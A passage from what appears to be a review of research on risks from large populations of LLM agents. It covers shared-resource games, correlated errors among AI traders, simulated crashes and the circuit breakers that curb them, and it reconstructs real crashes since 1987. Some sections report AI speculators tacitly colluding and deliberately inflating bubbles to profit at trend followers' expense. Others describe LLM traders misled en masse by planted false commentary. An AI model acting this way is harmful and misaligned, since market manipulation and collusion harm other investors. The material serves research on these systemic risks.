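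### From four agents to hundreds

A household in a group of four suffers much of the harm from its own overuse. Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). Asking an LLM to decide in every round would have been expensive at this scale, so they had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words and then write them as programs. Half the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The programs then played one another for 20 rounds.

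In their resource game, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy agent takes all of it. If everyone is restrained, the stock recovers fully each round. If a quarter are greedy, it declines towards 44% of its initial level, and if a third or more are, it declines towards zero. What a greedy agent gains when everyone else stays restrained depends on the size of the group:

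| Group size | Greedy agent's gain over 20 rounds | Loss to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 42% |
| 64 | 97% | 1.5% |

In the larger group, each agent's own use barely affects the stock, so each has more reason to be greedy. Together, the agents damage the stock as much as before.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. In the resource game, groups of four ended with 91% welfare and groups of 64 with 15%, where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% the best. Larger groups also did worse in a game about funding a public good, where welfare fell from 65% to 4%, and in one about jointly preventing a disaster, where it fell from 57% to 23%.

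Groups could do poorly even without greedy agents. Groups of 64 using only Gemini's collective strategies achieved about half of the possible welfare in the resource game, although the same model's strategies did well in groups of four. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size, so a test with only four agents would have missed this difference between the models.

The strategies can react to past rounds but can't be rewritten during play, and agents can't communicate or identify one another. The imitation results also depend on how strongly users respond to differences in payoff, although larger groups remained riskier at the other response strengths Willis and colleagues tried.

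### Do more capable agents do worse?

The main evidence for the claim is Mori and Johnson's comparison of model sizes, but other differences between the runs may explain the result. Johnson's study does not test the claim, because its more elaborate populations used the same small models with added learning rules and groups. In February 2026, the abstract of the first version of Willis and colleagues' study reported that newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The revised version compares three current models and does not repeat this finding.

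GovSim gave the opposite result, since only the most capable models sustained the resource for long. In the energy study, more reasoning effort at a ratio of 1.2 cut Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%, but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok. Most of the 2026 experiments used small, inexpensive models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest ones.

The two kinds of resource may reward different abilities. Agents that share a stock can each work out that they should take less, and that answer is right for all of them. In the El Farol game, some agents must request while others hold back, so better reasoning can lead all of them to the same wrong answer. They need a way to choose differently, such as a coin flip or an agreed rota. Such convergence would fit the correlation that Ross and colleagues found among more capable trading models, but no experiment has yet given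 the same models both kinds of resource and varied only their capability.

Scarcity has clearer support as an explanation. In the energy study's main comparison, the researchers changed only the renewal rate, keeping the prompt and demand the same, and every model went from preserving the reserve to draining it. When they instead raised demand and kept renewal fast, the models again drained the reserve.

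Prompts also matter a great deal, as the personalities in Mori and Johnson's game showed. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a fixed capacity. When the prompt asked for the highest profit in the current round, the agents settled at the selfish equilibrium. In an example with two agents that both value the whole capacity at 2, each bids 0.5 at this equilibrium and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each makes 0.9. When the prompt covered ten rounds and explained that everyone would gain from lower bids, the agents bid much less. This cooperation failed in larger groups if agents could see only the total of all bids, as is often the case for users of a real network. Lower bids also reduce the capacity owner's revenue, from 1 to 0.2 in the two-agent example.

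The effect of communication is less certain because most of these studies exclude it. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents that could talk formed social groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity. That looks better than the constant overload in Mori and Johnson's game, but the tasks differ too much to compare directly. GovSim's agents could talk every month, but most still exhausted the resource.

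Agents that talk to each other may also fail to reach a binding decision. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends GovSim so that five agents can write rules as short programs and vote on them. The rules can fine agents that take too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest setting, harvesting alone cannot support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them.

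## Simulated markets with AI traders

Traders also share a resource, namely the willingness of others to trade near the current price. If many sell at once, they run out of buyers near that price, and the price falls. The laboratory markets with LLM agents had at most two dozen traders, while agent-based simulations can include hundreds.

How prices move depends largely on what the agents respond to. Agents that trade on an estimate of an asset's value push the price towards that estimate, even if it is wrong. Agents that sell because the price has fallen push it down further, and agents that foresee this selling may profit from triggering it.

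### Why a shared error does not average out

Ross and colleagues showed that correlation puts a floor under the variance of the agents' average remainder, the part of their orders that does not correct the gap between price and value. The formula takes only a few steps to derive. With N remainders of variance σ² and average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair:

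Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²

Averaging divides the sum by N, and therefore divides its variance by N²:

σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The second term remains when N is large because the number of pairs grows as fast as N². With ten agents, the sum contains 10 variances and 90 covariances. With a thousand, it contains 1,000 variances and 999,000 covariances. Dividing by N² makes the variances negligible for large N, but the covariances still add up to about ρσ². If ρ is positive, each agent's remainder behaves like a part common to all agents plus a part private to that agent, and averaging removes only the private part.

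This floor carries over to prices. In the simplest version of the model, the price moves each round by the average order. Suppose that the corrections together close a fraction c of the gap each round, and that the remainders in one round are unrelated to those in the next. The variance of the gap then settles at

(variance of the average remainder) / (c(2 − c))

If c is 1, the gap has the same variance as the average remainder. If the agents make smaller corrections, with c = 0.1, the gap's variance is about five times as large. If c is above 1, the corrections overshoot, and at c = 2 the price no longer settles.

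### How alike the models are

The formula is true by definition, so the empirical question is how large ρ is. Ross and colleagues estimated it from scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged five answers per model and scenario, fitted a straight line to each model's orders as a function of the gap, and correlated what was left over. The floor of 0.010 and single-model variance of 0.021 imply a ρ of about 0.48:

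| Models averaged | Variance if independent | Variance at ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

The effective number of agents therefore can't rise much above two, however many models take part.

A leftover is not necessarily a mistake. If every model buys a little more when analysts are optimistic, ρ rises even when the analysts are right. This shared response becomes dangerous when the analysts are wrong, because all the models then make the same error at once.

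The link between correlation and capability has other weaknesses besides the small sample. A pair's average capability and whether its models shared a provider together explained 47% of the variation in correlation when capability was measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, and 58% when it was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. But weak models may answer more erratically, and random variation lowers the measured correlation even if the models share the same underlying bias. One very weak model could also have a large effect on the result. The paper lists Llama 3.2 3B, which is rated far below the others in Chatbot Arena, but it may have been left out of the analysis, which used only seven of the eight listed models.

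A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean a higher floor, because the floor depends on σ² too. For example, if better models raised ρ from 0.4 to 0.6 but halved σ² from 0.03 to 0.015, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.009. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability could affect both ρ and σ². They report that correlation rises with capability, but they don't report that the floor does.

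### Traders with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then put LLM agents into a simulated market for one asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other participants were a market maker, which quoted prices at a fixed 0.5% spread, and noise traders, which bought and sold at random. Each LLM agent saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate signal of the asset's value.

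As LLM agents replaced noise traders, the average distance between price and value fell steadily. At full participation it depended on how strongly the model reacted to a gap:

| Model in all seats | Order size per dollar of mispricing | Average pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet has the highest capability scores of the three models but priced the asset worst, because it traded most cautiously. Correlation between the traders explains little of this result, since every run used copies of a single model.

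In the next experiment, all agents read the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the commentary was generic and mixed, the agents priced the asset better than noise traders did, and every order they placed moved the price towards the asset's value. When all eight pieces claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure, the pricing error rose with the share of LLM agents, to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. The proportion of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

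The direction of this result is clearer than its size. If noise traders leave the price near 100, their average error over the three stages is about 10. Agents who fully believed the commentary would price the asset 20–30% too low, an error of 21 to 31, only two or three times as large. For the error to be five to seven times as large, the agents' price must have fallen well below the false value, or the noise traders' price must have stayed unusually close to the true one.

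These runs show harm from an error the agents shared more than from a feedback loop. The commentary did not respond to the price, and the agents' reactions to the price damped its movements, although they pulled it towards the wrong target. A loop would arise if falling prices made the commentary gloomier and agents then read it.

Volatility also rose with the share of LLM agents in both conditions. Under generic commentary, this isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a price that tracks a jump in value from 100 to 120 has to move more than one that doesn't.

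The paper's appendix identifies another source of correlation, which using different models would not remove. All agents start with the same portfolio, so they run out of cash or shares at about the same time and must then act alike, whatever model they use. Real investors start with different portfolios, though those who follow a popular strategy may also reach their limits together.

### Agents that sell when the price falls

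Wang and Saxena simulated agents that respond to the price itself. They first measured how three LLMs would trade a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations, asking each model three times per situation. The situations differed in the price change over the last five minutes, whether the holding had lost 3%, and whether there was an unverified report of trouble at the company.

The models reacted differently to price changes. GPT-5.6 Luna never traded on a price change alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen by 6% and the holding was already at a loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money. All three usually sold everything after the bad report.

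The researchers turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to as many as 800 simulated agents, each of which makes a decision every four minutes. The market runs for an hour and trades an asset worth $100. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Price impact rises up to fivefold when the price becomes volatile, so the market gets thinner in a crash.

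To create a crash without any attacker, a large seller disposes of 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. The price should stop falling about $9.17 below value, where the value traders buy at the same rate. This agrees with the simulated fall of 9.2%. DeepSeek agents made it worse:

| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall | Implied loop gain (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | – |
| 200 | 13.8% | 0.33 |
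| 400 | 17.3% | 0.47 |
| 800 | 23.7% | 0.61 |

The last column comes from the formula s/(1 − g). In the formula's worked example, g doubled when the number of agents did, but here it grows more slowly, partly because an agent that has sold all its shares can't sell them again. With 800 Gemini agents, some of which bought as the price dropped, the fall deepened only to 11.6%. Luna agents had no effect.

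Small shocks could also turn into crashes. A slower sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by 2.6% without agents and by 6.7% with 400 DeepSeek agents.

Wang and Saxena repeated the large sale with other settings to see what the amplification depends on:

| Change to the simulation | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 DeepSeek-style agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 9.2% | 35.9% |
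| Half as many value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Price impact stays constant | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Agents decide at different intervals (1–10 minutes) | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personalities | 9.2% | 14.1% |

About half the damage comes from the market becoming thinner, since the agents add 8.1 points when it does and 4.2 when it doesn't. Speed matters even more, because agents that decide every minute can react to one another's sales several times before the value traders have absorbed them. This supports Danielsson and Uthemann's concern about faster crises, at least in a market where buyers don't speed up too.

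Mixing models helped because a third of the agents were copies of Luna, which doesn't react to price changes. But variety can also make a crash worse. When the researchers gave Luna agents the five personalities, the ones told to follow trends started selling when prices fell, and 400 agents deepened the crash from 9.2% to 12.7%. Adding different agents makes a population safer only if they react less or in the opposite direction.

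#### A common trigger without a price loop

The false report caused crashes in another way, by leading agents to sell everything within the same four minutes, faster than the value traders could buy. By itself, the report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents reading it, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents this happened in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more it happened in all of them. The other two models, including Luna, gave similar results, so the crash did not require agents to react to the price.

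Spreading out the sales raises the number of agents needed to crash the market. When agents decided at different intervals, 400 of them crashed it in only 13% of runs, but 600 still did so in 97%.

### Halts and loss limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena tested several ways to stop these crashes. An automatic halt blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls by more than three times its normal variation within a minute. Loss limits cap the size of each agent's holding and stop the agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full holding. Both work on prices and positions without calling the LLM, so a slow or deceived model can't delay them.

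The researchers compared these controls with the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. This is a circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when the price crosses a stated limit. In the simulation, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents:

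| Setting | False report | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Loss limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the false report. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price, and the gap between them stayed too small to trigger the pause. In the larger sale, the pause started about twice per run and prevented roughly half of the extra fall.

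The effect of a loss limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. The limits in the table stop the agent from trading. Stop-loss orders instead sell the agent's holding, in this case after a 3% loss. They protect an individual investor, but they were the strongest amplifier in the study. With these orders, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold.

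A drawback of the halt is that it also interrupts calm markets, on average 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. It does not seem to trap investors when bad news is true. When the asset really lost 8% of its value, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, leaving their owners worse off than if they had kept the asset. With the halt and loss limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

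These results are good, but they come from a simulated market in which no participant anticipates the controls. Nobody hurries to sell before a halt, and the value traders keep buying while the agents are frozen. In the bank-run models, by contrast, depositors withdraw early because they expect to be unable to withdraw later.

### Speculators who plan for other traders' reactions

All these agents treat the price as outside their influence. A trader who can foresee how others will react may make money by setting off the reaction, so agents that understood their effect on the price would not necessarily be safer.

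Suppose a share is worth $100, and its price rises by $1 for every 10 shares bought and falls by $1 for every 10 sold. A speculator buys 100 shares at an average of $105, pushing the price to $110. For each dollar the price has risen, investors who follow trends buy 11 shares, and arbitrageurs, who bet on prices returning to their true value, sell 5. These trades add up to a net purchase of 60 shares, which lifts the price to $116. The speculator then sells all 100 shares at an average of $111, making a profit of $600 and lowering the price to $106. The trend followers now hold shares that are priced below what they paid.

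The loop gain of the other traders, g, is 0.6 here, since a $1 rise in the price leads to a further rise of $0.60. If the trend followers bought only 3 shares for each dollar, g would be −0.2. The price would fall to $108 before the speculator sold, and the speculator would lose $200. The profit in this example is $1,000 × g, so the speculator profits only if the feedback is amplifying.

Several speculators would find this harder to carry out together. If two of them hold 50 shares each when the price reaches $116, the first to sell gets $113.50 a share on average and the second $108.50. Each therefore wants to sell before the other, and the plan may fail. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, calls this problem time inconsistency and adds that speculators also have little means of punishing someone who breaks the plan before a large bubble has formed.

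Dou, Goldstein and Ji examined whether AI traders can overcome these obstacles. In earlier work, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, they had simulated informed speculators that used ordinary Q-learning. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls such learners reactive because they respond only to past results. Without communicating, the speculators learned to trade less aggressively on their information than competitors normally would, and all earned more as a result. When the market had little random trading, they kept trading cautiously because an aggressive trade would push the price past a threshold and provoke aggressive trading by the others. When random trading was heavy, they traded cautiously only because they had abandoned aggressive strategies after a few bad results, much as Q-learners in the fund game stopped staying invested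 after a few defaults. At intermediate levels of random trading, they competed. Collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

In the newer work, the learning speculators also have a planning module that lets them anticipate how an action will change later conditions. The market contains investors who buy after rises and sell after falls, and arbitrageurs with limited resources. According to Dou, when trend following was strong, the speculators learned to trade aggressively together, create a bubble and then unwind their positions together. They could also do the reverse, driving a price below value. They again used price-triggered rules, though more elaborate ones, and did not communicate.

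Goldstein illustrates this with a rise in an asset's true value. The speculators drive the price well above the new value and then bring it back down, profiting at the expense of trend followers. Reactive Q-learners did not produce this pattern. Planning therefore increased instability here, whereas in the shared-resource experiments a lack of planning was one suspected reason agents drained the resource. Planning protects a resource only if the planner benefits from its survival, but these speculators benefit from the price swing.

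The result depends on having enough trend followers to exploit. Wang and Saxena's measurements suggest that some LLM agents could act as trend followers when prices fall, since DeepSeek sold after falls. But no study here put planning speculators and LLM agents in the same market. Trend followers who keep losing money may also run out of funds or learn to stop.

### What carries over to real markets

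Goldstein argues that experiments with AI agents avoid a common problem of experiments with people, because an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market and so behaves the same way in both. This is plausible for Q-learners, though one trained in one market may be badly prepared for another, but it is doubtful for LLMs. When Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a hoax that had moved real markets years earlier, it sold in 28% of cases and mostly identified the hoax in the others. After they changed one name in the text, it sold in 96% of cases. Anand and colleagues had also found that investors in their fund game redeemed less when the prompt did not mention money.

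Even if the agents behave identically, the simulated market around them is much simpler than a real one. Its price rule determines what happens as the number of agents grows. Under Ross and colleagues' rule, adding identical agents does not increase their effect on the price. In Wang and Saxena's market, each sale affects the price separately, so more agents do more damage. When the researchers made that market five times deeper, it took about five times as many agents to cause a crash.

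Liquidity providers cannot leave the market in either simulation. Ross and colleagues' market maker keeps the same spread however much it loses, and Wang and Saxena's value traders buy more as the price falls and never run out of money. Real dealers may withdraw once they have lost enough capital, which would make a crash worse than in these simulations. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) models this withdrawal and derives a threshold at which market makers stop trading. It also finds hysteresis, meaning that market makers resume trading only once conditions are better than when they left.

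Other simplifications probably exaggerate the danger. Wang and Saxena's agents all hold 300 shares of the same stock and usually sell them in a single order. When DeepSeek agents split each sale into four orders, the larger crash reached 11.2% instead of 17.3%. New buyers attracted by a low price would also soften a crash, but the simulation has none beyond its value traders.

The number of runs limits how precise the results are. Ross and colleagues ran each setting five times in their first market experiment and three times in the one with commentary. Wang and Saxena used 50 runs for most settings, but more runs only average out random price movements. They can't correct errors in the agents' behaviour, which is based on nine answers per situation. Redrawing those answers at random changed the 17.3% fall only slightly, to between 15.8% and 18.1%. The share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek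 agents turned the smaller sale into a crash varied much more, from 40% to 100%.

### The scale of agent trading in late 2026

AI agents already trade for ordinary investors. Wang and Saxena write that the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, and they name several smaller services. They note that the 1,500 agents needed to crash their deeper simulated market would equal about 1% of those accounts.

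That comparison assumes that all 1,500 trade the same stock using the same model's decisions. Each simulated agent has $30,000 in that stock, so together they hold $45 million. We cannot tell from the number of accounts how much money they contain, how often the agents trade or which models they use. Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which market participants use which algorithms, so he and his colleagues rely on simulation.

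LLM agents are also slow compared with other automated traders. TradingAgents, a widely copied academic design, takes more than four minutes to decide, while high-frequency traders react in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. For now, LLM agents are more likely to add to a fall in prices over several minutes than to trigger one within a second.

Published tests of trading agents reveal little about how those agents would behave in large numbers. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found 80 studies that evaluated complete LLM trading systems, of which only 47 explicitly accounted for transaction costs. Many such evaluations are backtests, which replay recorded prices. Backtests treat the environment as fixed because an agent's orders can't change those prices. An agent can therefore look prudent in a backtest even if it would deepen a crash when trading alongside many others.

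Far more people take advice from AI than let it trade for them. *Machine Spirits* cites a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group in which 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Among those who used AI, 37% had used it for investment research and recommendations. People can ignore advice or wait a day to act on it, which spreads out their orders. But similar advice could still lead many clients to sell at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) studies this possibility in a simulation of AI wealth management.

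## Reconstructions of market crashes since 1987

Unlike in the simulated markets, buyers and market makers in real crashes could leave, and many did. Investigators have reconstructed several crashes from records of who traded what and when. In each case they had to work out how much of the fall came from traders reacting to falling prices and how much from outside news. In the formula s/(1 − g), the loop gain g equals the share of the final fall due to reactions, so an estimate of that share is also a rough estimate of g.

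In the five crashes below, the sellers mostly followed fixed rules or used older kinds of trading program. LLM agents play no part in any of the accounts.

### October 1987: portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was meant to limit losses by using a computer model to calculate how much a pension fund or other institution should move from shares into cash as prices fell. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the crash, reported that a typical model required a fund to sell more than 20% of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. The firms that ran these models mostly sold stock index futures instead of shares. These contracts follow the price of the whole market and were quicker and cheaper to trade. The strategy relied on a fund finding buyers whenever it needed to sell. A single fund could count on that, but by October 1987 the models covered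 $60–90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year.

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October. The government reported a larger trade deficit than markets had expected, and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Interest rates rose, shares in takeover candidates dropped and portfolio insurers started to sell. By Friday's close the market had lost about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion of shares by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion, so anyone who understood the rule could expect more selling. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares.

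On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold $4.0 billion of futures, more than 40% of the futures sales by anyone other than market makers, and $1.7 billion of shares. Index arbitrageurs spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. They buy futures and sell the matching shares when futures are cheaper, which normally keeps the two prices close together.

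Then several groups withdrew. From about 2 p.m., many arbitrageurs stopped trading because the stock exchange's order system had become too slow. Without their buying, futures fell far below share prices. The gap made shares look expensive and put off potential buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes. Specialists, the dealers responsible for orderly trading in particular shares, bought $486 million of shares on Monday but sold more than $450 million on Tuesday. Some dealers in shares traded off the exchanges didn't answer the phone, and the number of the 50 largest that took no part in the automatic system for small orders rose from four on Monday to 18 on Tuesday.

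The Task Force also blamed a few aggressive traders who foresaw the insurers' sales and sold ahead of them, much as the planning speculators in simulated markets exploited trend followers. But according to its own tables, traders in this category bought $5.8 billion of shares and futures on Monday and sold about $4.3 billion. They may have sold early and bought back later at lower prices, but over the whole day they absorbed part of the insurers' selling.

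Tuesday's halt in futures trading was close to an experiment. It began at 12:15 p.m. and stopped most of the insurers from selling, and the Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. After futures trading resumed, the insurers sold again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The timing suggests that their sales were driving the market. But the halt may also have lifted the Dow by removing the cheap futures that some buyers preferred to shares, and by hiding the alarming gap between the two prices. The Dow also rose again later, when insurers were free to sell, after large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

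Another test is whether prices bounced back, as they should when forced selling stops and the news stays the same. The Dow fell 769 points between 13 October and its close on the 19th, then settled 160 to 260 points above that low. By this test, the loop caused only about a fifth to a third of the fall. This estimate may be too low, because the funds that had sold did not have to buy their shares back.

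#### How so little selling could move prices so far

In the Task Force's tables, portfolio insurers' sales from 14 to 20 October total about $13.7 billion, while US shares lost about $1 trillion in value. Many economists thought the sales were far too small to cause such a crash. As Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) recount in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, the usual assumption was that selling 1% of all shares lowers their price by at most 1%. Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers' sales on 19 October were only 0.2% of the market's value. On the usual assumption, those sales would lower prices by at most 0.2%, about a hundredth of the actual fall.

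Gennotte and Leland (1990) later offered an explanation in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. In their model, investors use prices as evidence of what shares are worth, so even a small amount of hedging can cause a crash. Brunnermeier and Pedersen summarise the cause as unequal information about how much portfolio insurers are trading. Investors who know that insurers caused a fall see a bargain and buy, but others may take the fall as bad news and lower their bids, much as lenders who see only prices raise their margins.

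Kyle and Obizhaeva argue instead that the market was much shallower than economists had assumed. They estimate that trading in the whole market runs about 225 times as fast as trading in a less liquid individual share. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of that share's daily volume every day for 225 days. They measured price impact from about 400,000 orders for US shares in 2001–05 and scaled it up to the whole market. On this basis, the insurers' sales in 1987 would have caused a fall of 17%. The actual fall was 32%. If the other 15 points were the outside shock, g was about 0.5. But Kyle and Obizhaeva suspect that hurried selling and breakdowns in trading caused some of those 15 points, in which case g was higher.

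The two explanations imply different remedies. If investors mistook the sales for bad news, insurers could have reduced the damage by announcing their sales in advance. In Kyle and Obizhaeva's theory, the sellers' motives make little difference, so the insurers would have needed to sell less, or sell more slowly.

### August 2007: hedge funds with the same positions

In August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered sudden losses. Khandani and Lo quote Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer describing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Moves that large should almost never happen if returns follow a bell curve estimated from past data, but those data came from a period when similar funds had not all been selling at once.

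The funds ranked companies on measures such as asset value relative to share price, or recent earnings growth. They bought highly ranked shares and sold short the poorly ranked ones, meaning that they borrowed and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Funds that used similar rankings ended up with similar positions.

No public record shows which funds sold or how much, so Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, inferred the sales from their effects. Suppose many funds own share A and have sold share B short. When one fund closes these positions, it sells A and buys back B. This lowers A's price and raises B's, so every other fund with the same positions loses on both, even without news about either company. A researcher can simulate such a portfolio with public prices and look for sudden losses. Using portfolios based on five measures of value, Khandani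 and Lo found evidence that funds had started to reduce their positions in July. They then used transaction records to time two waves of sales, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August.

Khandani and Lo simulated a second strategy, which imitates a market maker, to find out whether anyone had withdrawn capital. It buys shares that have just fallen and sells shares that have just risen, so it makes money if prices reverse. The strategy was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but lost heavily during it. They concluded that funds across the market were reducing their debts, and that real market makers withdrew capital starting on 8 August.

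This method is better at dating the sales than at explaining them. General economic news is an unlikely cause, because it tends to move the shares a fund owns and those it has sold short in the same direction. But news that specifically hurt the highly ranked companies would produce the same losses. The first seller, its motive and the amount sold remain unknown. Kyle and Obizhaeva left this episode out of their study because they lacked sales data.

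### 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe had unsettled US markets, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. The staffs of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares, reconstructed what followed in a joint report. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary. The events below concern the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly and rarely hold much.

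| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts an automatic program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought some of these contracts, start selling too. The price falls by about 3%. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, but their net purchases are only about 200. |
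| 2:45:28 | The exchange's automatic safeguard pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover. |

The sell program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. This trading brought in no lasting buyers, although high volume normally means that plenty of people are willing to buy.

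In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) says that arbitrageurs spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. Many automated traders in individual shares then paused or withdrew, and a few shares briefly traded at one cent.

#### How much one order explains

Chilton wrote that the order sent the markets into shock, but also that there was "no one culprit". The order's size alone cannot explain the crash. It was 1.5% of average daily volume, for which Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts a fall of 0.6%, but the actual fall was 5.1%. The program had also sold only about 35,000 contracts by the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 while the price was recovering.

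Kyle and Obizhaeva think the order's unusual speed magnified its effect, which would make the order a better explanation for the crash. If the order's predicted impact of 0.6% was the whole outside shock, g was about 0.88, the highest figure for any of these crashes. But the market was already short of buyers and worried about Europe, so the real shock was probably larger and g smaller.

Investigators have also disagreed about the high-frequency traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used detailed records of all E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before, and concluded that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. In the version published in 2017, Kirilenko and colleagues report that these traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell.

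The busiest traders in the futures market did not switch off their programs, but they could never have absorbed an order of this size. By 2:41 they had taken on a net total of only about 3,300 contracts. A market that depends on such traders can run out of buyers even when they trade as usual.

### September 2022: pension funds and UK government bonds

UK pension schemes owe payments for decades ahead, and the present cost of these payments rises when interest rates fall. Many schemes protected themselves against this through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold UK government bonds (gilts) that also gain value when rates fall. The funds buy some of these gilts with borrowed money. If gilt prices drop, lenders demand more collateral, and a fund has to find cash or sell gilts.

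Suppose a fund has gilts worth 300 and debt of 200, giving it leverage of 3. A 20% fall in gilt prices doubles its leverage to 6. To return to 3, it must either get 40 in cash from the pension schemes that own it or sell gilts worth 120, so it may have to sell if the schemes are slow to provide the cash.

On 23 September 2022, the UK government announced a "mini-budget" that loosened fiscal policy. Gilt yields, the interest rates implied by gilt prices, rose by more than one percentage point in four days. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, estimate that LDI funds' selling caused half of the fall in gilt prices and that fiscal policy probably caused the other half, which makes g about 0.5. The working paper behind this estimate, *Fire sales of safe assets*, puts the discount caused by forced sales at about 10%. Many pension schemes had enough money to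 support their LDI funds, but operational problems and the way the schemes divided their assets slowed the payments. Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis* reports that LDI funds sold £36 billion of gilts in three weeks.

The dealers who normally buy gilts also seem to have reached their limits. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) found that trading costs rose sharply, even for investors unconnected with LDI funds. The spread of prices more than doubled within days, and prices differed significantly between dealers.

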